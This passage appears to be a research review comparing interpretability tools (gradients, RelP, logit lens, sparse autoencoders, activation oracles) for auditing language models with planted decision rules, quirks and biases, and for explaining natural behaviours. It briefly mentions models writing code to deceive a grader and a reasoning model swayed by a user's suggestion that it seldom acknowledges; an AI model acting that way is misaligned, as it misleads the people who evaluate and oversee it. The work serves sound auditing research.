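The prefill results with faithful explanations also don't show whether GPT-5.1 will name many fields when it has good reason to. It reached an average field F1 of 80.5% there, but an agent that never named more than two fields, and always chose correctly, would average 87%.

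One simple test would be to take the four highest-scoring fields for each depth-4 model and measure recall without GPT-5.1. High recall would mean that RelP's scores are not the problem. Another test would be to rerun the extraction without the instructions to be brief, which would show how much those instructions lower recall.

### Fewer and more examples

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3, 5, 20 and 50 examples. With 3 examples, RelP's accuracy is 10.1 to 10.3 points above the baseline on models without explanations and on models with false ones. With 10, its lead is 4.7 and 3.7 points, respectively. All the methods improve with more examples, and the gaps between them narrow. RelP's lead in field F1 on the car models is also largest with 3 to 5 examples.

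A readout helps most when there are too few examples to determine even a simple rule. With known thresholds there are 20 possible one-field rules, and on average about 2.4 of the 19 wrong ones fit three random examples. Ten examples eliminate nearly all the wrong rules. If RelP identifies the right field, three examples may be enough to recover a one-field rule that would otherwise be ambiguous.

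Three examples are too few for deeper rules, even with a perfect readout of the fields. The table shows the ceiling for someone who knows the fields and thresholds, calculated with the earlier formula for different numbers of examples.

| Examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 79% | 67% | 59% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 87% | 74% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 86% |
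| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Most of the ten-point lead with three examples therefore probably comes from shallow rules, although the published results don't divide it by depth.

At depth 4, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 50 raises the ceiling by 24 points, while RelP adds 3.6 points with 10 examples. An investigator who can collect more decisions may gain more from doing so than from using any current readout. Choosing the inputs would help too, since 10 random examples reach fewer than eight of the 16 leaves on average. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose its own inputs as a next step, especially for deep rules.

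## Tests on retrained models and other tasks

*Pando*'s results all come from models that one team trained with one method. This training can change a model in ways unrelated to the planted rule, and some readouts may be more sensitive to those changes than others. Zhong and colleagues varied the wording of the training text and mixed in general text, but always used the same kind of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues changed the training method and reran nine of the tools. Other studies have tested related tools without planted decision trees, on behaviours from ordinary use, on prompts in which one example determines the rule, and on long chains of reasoning.

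### What the original training damaged

Apart from its planted behaviour, a model organism should stay close to the model it came from, Wang and colleagues argue. They compared the car models with the original Gemma on several measures:

- General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.
- Chat quality is the score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades replies to open-ended questions.
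- Naturalness of reasoning depends on how often a judge model can tell the car model's worked answers to maths problems from Gemma's. If the judge is right with probability $p$, the score is $2(1-p)$, so a judge that can only guess gives a score of 100%.

Each of the 80 car models without explanations has a retrained counterpart with the same rule, number of examples and 95% accuracy threshold. The original training only made the correct answer more likely. The new models used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. The table gives averages as percentages of Gemma's own level.

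| Measure | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| Chat quality | 85.7 | 94.1 |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 46.7 | 88.0 |

A naturalness score of 46.7% means that the judge identified the car model's reasoning about 77% of the time. In the original models, chat quality fell as the rules got deeper, from 89.6% of Gemma's level at depth 1 to 79.6% at depth 4. Deeper rules were also harder to install with DPO. The default settings worked for all 20 rules at depth 1 but only seven of the 20 at depth 4, and the other 13 needed more aggressive training.

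A fourth measure was whether traces of car buying appeared in the average difference between the two models' activations on web text. Almost none appeared in either set, so the original training had not left an obvious signature that would have given some tools an unfair advantage.

### Which tools depend on the quality of the model

GPT-5.1's results varied between runs, so Wang and colleagues repeated each trial five times, dropped the highest and lowest accuracies and averaged the other three. They then checked whether a tool's accuracy improved most on the models whose quality had improved most. The table below gives the accuracies that Zhong and colleagues published for the original car models. The added $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a tool's accuracy changes that the changes in the four quality measures explain, beyond what rule depth explains. The last column gives the probability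 that a relationship at least this strong would arise by chance.

| Tool | Original accuracy (%) | Added $R^2$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 80.6 | 0.14 | 0.024 |
| Gradient saliency | 76.7 | 0.01 | 0.907 |
| Prefill | 75.8 | 0.02 | 0.761 |
| SAE gradients | 75.2 | 0.09 | 0.146 |
| Residual-token similarity | 75.1 | 0.04 | 0.547 |
| Examples only | 74.4 | 0.01 | 0.948 |
| Logit lens | 74.2 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
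| Circuit tracing | 73.0 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.6 | 0.02 | 0.850 |

With 80 models, four unrelated measures would explain about 0.05 of the variance by chance, so most of these values mean little. The logit lens is the clear exception. Its accuracy tended to rise on models whose general knowledge and chat quality rose, and this relationship stays significant whichever single model Wang and colleagues leave out. The relationship for circuit tracing is also significant after they correct for testing nine tools, but leaving out one model can raise its p-value to 0.23.

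RelP shows a weaker pattern in the opposite direction, tending to do worse, or improve less, on the models whose chat quality improved most. This pattern isn't statistically significant after the correction. If it is real, though, RelP's lead over the logit lens would shrink as chat quality improves, both because the logit lens does better and because RelP does worse or improves less.

Comparing models before and after retraining matters because simply comparing good models with bad ones would be misleading. Among the original models, GPT-5.1 did better on those with higher general knowledge and chat quality, even when it saw only the ten examples, which are equally accurate for every model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rules that are simpler than their trees, because training these easy rules into a model also does less damage. When they controlled for how well a one-field rule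 could match each model, the correlations with general knowledge and chat quality fell close to zero.

The before-and-after design removes most of this problem, since both versions of a model follow the same rule, but it may not remove all of it. A complicated rule does more damage, so retraining has more to repair, and the lens may also have more room to improve. The examples-only baseline can't rule this out, because GPT-5.1 gets the same examples both times, so its accuracy changes only by chance.

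Wang and colleagues measured three of the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained partly on web text, one for each rule depth up to 3. These models had slightly better general knowledge than those trained without it, but much worse chat quality, about 37% below Gemma's. The logit lens had still done unusually well on models of this kind, so chat quality alone seems unlikely to decide whether the lens works.

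### Whether the order of the tools changed

The regression shows how changes in accuracy varied from model to model, but not whether a tool improved on average. For example, the lens could have gained accuracy on half of the models and lost as much on the rest. Wang and colleagues don't report any tool's average accuracy before or after retraining, so their results don't show whether the ranking of the tools changed. Averaging the accuracies they collected for each tool would show this. Based on the published figures for the original models, the lens would have to gain 2.5 points to match gradient saliency and 6.4 points to match RelP, if the accuracies of those two stayed the same.

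For one model, whose depth-3 rule involves brand, seats and price, accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56% before retraining to 76% afterwards. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule about price alone in four of five runs before retraining, and a rule about brand and price in four of five runs afterwards.

The readouts suggest why. Six of the ten example cars were BMWs that the model rejected. In the lens's lists for those cars, brand names appeared among the top ten words 13 times before retraining and 64 times after it. For the two BMWs that the model accepted, brand names disappeared from the lists after retraining. The lens therefore seems to have shown a fact in the retrained model when it counted towards the decision, not just because it was present.

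One possible but untested explanation is that the original training pushes down every word except the correct answer, whereas DPO mainly changes the balance between the preferred and rejected answers. Other words the model was already likely to produce, such as "BMW", could then stay near the top of the list.

A 20-point gain on one model would raise an average over 80 models by only a quarter of a point. The example is also inconsistent, because Wang and colleagues write that brand alone predicts about 84% of this model's answers on random inputs, but elsewhere they put its best one-field rule at about 56% on the 100 test inputs. If the 84% figure is right, GPT-5.1 could have found the brand rule from the examples, eight of which fit the rule, and the lens may only have drawn attention to it.

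### Other planted behaviours

Wang and colleagues found a similar link in the Model Organism Lottery, a collection of small OLMo models by Andrzej Szablewski and colleagues. These models have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. The 19 models cover three quirks, with up to seven training methods per quirk. Here the lens's score is the probability it gives to words related to the quirk. Among models with the same quirk, the rank correlation between this score and MMLU was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.92). The correlation was 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with naturalness of reasoning.

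The training method accounts for most of this correlation. For the same quirk, a model trained with DPO had a higher lens score than one trained by ordinary fine-tuning 96% of the time. DPO models also scored higher on MMLU, so it is unclear whether keeping a model's general abilities intact helps the lens, or whether DPO separately improves both the lens score and those abilities. A version of the lens that reads the difference between the trained model and its base showed no such correlation.

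A lens can detect these quirks more easily than it can detect a car-buying rule, because each quirk has its own vocabulary, as hidden words do. Even so, quirk-related words had very low probabilities. In the submarine models, they had about 0.07% to 0.09% probability after DPO and 0.016% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The link between quality and legibility isn't universal, either. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 medical models based on Llama 3.1 8B, each with a bias concerning patients' race, gender or age. They applied the Jacobian lens to these models and measured the share of words in its output that related to the bias. Models with better chat quality tended to have a higher share for the race bias (a correlation of 0.29) but a lower share for gender (−0.40) and age (−0.49). Making model organisms more realistic can therefore make them easier or harder to read with a lens, depending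 on the behaviour.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers put the behaviour into all of these models. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to study behaviours that arise on their own. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A stronger model looks for anything unexpected in the responses. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge reviews the evidence.

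In one case, a user's program had a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than the first parameter, then adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the error in only one of 30. The parameter names were decision-relevant inputs in the same sense as *Pando*'s fields.

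The experiments provide the questions for a test of interpretability tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigating agent thought each one worth testing.

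In some runs, the predictor could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of an activation in ordinary language.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each chosen position, with their labels.

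For both Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, none of the tools improved on reading the conversation. This held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight.

The predictor made some use of the tools. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus reach the right answer. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant fact or were misleading, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

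Karvonen and colleagues' main explanation is that the tools describe facts without connecting them. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but these were usually already visible in the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. The lens and SAE readouts in *Pando* similarly fail to distinguish the facts a model represents from the facts it uses.

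Readout tools had done better on models with planted secrets because narrow training often leaves a concept active that appears nowhere in the prompt. An investigator can then find the secret by looking for concepts unrelated to the prompt. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, and the readout doesn't distinguish it from the rest of the prompt's content.

In a shorter account of the work, Karvonen and colleagues are cautious about how far the result extends. Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, but people mostly use these tools when they have no such test. The behaviours studied were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More elaborate behaviours, like writing code to deceive a grader, might have clearer representations. Investigators also often want to know what a model believed, and a description of its state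 may be useful in itself for that purpose. They still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until a tool does better on a test like theirs.

CHIVE does not test gradient methods. All three of its tools read activations, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that causal questions may require access to a model's weights or circuits. Their rules exclude steering and activation patching because those interventions come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Gradient saliency on the original conversation would change neither the prompt nor the activations, so it could fit the rules. In the randomNum case, an investigator could take the gradient of the score for "9" minus the score for "11" at the point where Gemma states the upper limit, then check whether the parameter names stand out. This would be harder when no single word expresses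 the behaviour, as with a change of tone in a story.

### One example that settles the rule

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tested gradients on a task other than *Pando*'s. Each prompt lists examples from which the model has to work out a rule. In one task, every example but one turns two letters into four, which fits both "add two letters" and "double the number of letters". The remaining example turns three letters into five, which shows that the rule is to add two. A good attribution method should give that example a high score.

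The main tests used ten examples, so a random guess would put the decisive one first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time. They covered six tasks, including one that only required the model to look up a value, and six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each task and discarded the questions it got wrong. Their gradient norm is very close to gradient saliency in *Pando*, but it uses the right answer and the competing rule's answer instead of "yes" and "no", and whole examples instead of fields.

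Deleting examples one at a time worked best overall. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly by design, because the correct rule can't be inferred without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm tended to do best, gradient times input was no improvement, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did badly because the points on the path between an empty prompt and the real one no longer describe the same task, so the gradients there are irrelevant.

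Gradient methods tended to do worse as models grew. Asking the model which example had been most informative worked better in larger models, at least on some tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 50 or 100 did not hurt gradient methods and sometimes improved them, but it made the model's own answers less reliable. *Pando* used only a 2-billion-parameter model, so gradients might have a smaller lead in larger models, especially over asking the model directly.

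No method succeeded on three of the tasks, possibly in part because of problems with the answer key. In one task, the answer depends either on whether the verb is "like" or on whether the object is a city. When the researchers removed the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B always used the verb rule. That rule was correct in half of the questions, so the model would have answered those correctly without the example. Deletion ranked the decisive example first in 50.3% of questions, as expected if deletion succeeded whenever the example affected the answer and almost never otherwise.

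Ye and colleagues treat such defaults as a limitation of attribution methods. But if removing an example leaves the answer unchanged, that example is not relevant to the model's decision on that prompt, even if a person would need it to infer the rule. A method that gave it a low score would be marked down for describing the model correctly. The same problem affects another of the three tasks almost as strongly, so the low scores there are little evidence of how well gradients work.

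### High scores on whitespace

Attribution can also point to tokens that seem to have no meaning. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied two models that reason at length before answering. The models read a story about a personal conflict and judged whether its author was in the wrong. Some prompts added the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. In a search of 500 responses from the Gemma model, the researchers found four that mentioned the suggestion.

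To locate the suggestion's influence, Im and colleagues ran the model over a finished response twice, with and without the suggestion in the prompt, and compared its next-word predictions at every point. They then trained a small network to edit the residual stream halfway through the model so that its predictions under one prompt matched those under the other. They used integrated gradients to divide the improvement in this match among the edits at each token position.

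Many of the highest scores fell on whitespace, formatting marks and the wording of the question. In the Gemma model, the top 5% of positions included 29.5% of the four-space indents, 23.1% of the blank lines and 29.5% of the occurrences of "wrong". The pattern was weaker for DeepSeek, where the words "wrong", "user" and "author" stood out. Full stops and commas are on DeepSeek's list mainly because they are common. About 5% of full stops and 4% of commas had high scores, close to the 5% average for all positions.

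The scores on whitespace partly reflected a real effect on the models' predictions. In the unedited models, Im and colleagues swapped activations between the two prompts at the whitespace or punctuation positions and at the question. This recovered only 16.2% of the difference in predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, but that was several times more than swapping the same number of random positions recovered.

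The user's sentence changed the judgement. The indents carried some of its influence because the model had stored information derived from it at those positions. An investigator who read the scores as a list of important words would wrongly conclude that formatting had swayed the model. *Pando* avoids this mistake by taking its gradients at the token embeddings, before information has moved between positions.

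Im and colleagues also report a poor result for RelP. They removed individual edits and compared the effect of each removal with the edit's attribution score. The table gives the median rank correlation within a response.

| Score | Gemma 4 model | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

RelP's scores predicted the effects less well than the size of the edit alone. They came from a single backward pass with no edits in place, while integrated gradients averaged over 16 points between no edits and the full set. The researchers measured the effects by removing edits from the full set, so RelP was using slopes from a distant point. A plain gradient taken with no edits in place might have done just as badly, but they did not test one. They also checked only ten edits per response, half of them chosen for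 their high scores. When they included every position for a few responses, the correlations for integrated gradients were lower too.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | What counts as the truth | Competing inputs | Methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained car models | A planted rule | 10 fields | Gradient saliency, RelP, logit lens, residual-token similarity, SAE gradients, circuit tracing |
| CHIVE | The measured effect of editing a real prompt | One proposed edit at a time | Activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders |
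| One decisive example | The example needed to infer the rule | 10, 50 or 100 examples | Deletion, gradient norm, gradient times input, integrated gradients, attention weights, asking the model |
| Reasoning with a suggestion | The effect of removing an edit inside the model | Every token position, with 10 checked per response | Integrated gradients, RelP |

Only the study of retrained car models compared gradients, lenses and sparse autoencoders on the same test, and it published no averages. The evidence that gradients outperform the other families of methods therefore still comes from the original *Pando* models. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on those models, and CHIVE's result agrees with that finding. The test with one decisive example supports the plain gradient norm but didn't compare it with a lens or a sparse autoencoder.

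The tests also differ in how much searching they require. In *Pando* and in the test by Ye and colleagues, a method has to find the relevant input among many, and gradients help by narrowing the list. CHIVE's predictor already has a candidate and has to determine whether it matters. A shortlist would be less useful there, but a measure of sensitivity might be more useful, because the false claims are about facts that are in the prompt but have little effect on the behaviour.

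The ranking of the gradient methods changes from one test to another. RelP beats the plain gradient norm in *Pando*. Integrated gradients rank last among the gradient methods in the test with one decisive example, but in the reasoning study they predict the effects of edits far better than RelP does. No study has compared all three on the same planted rules.
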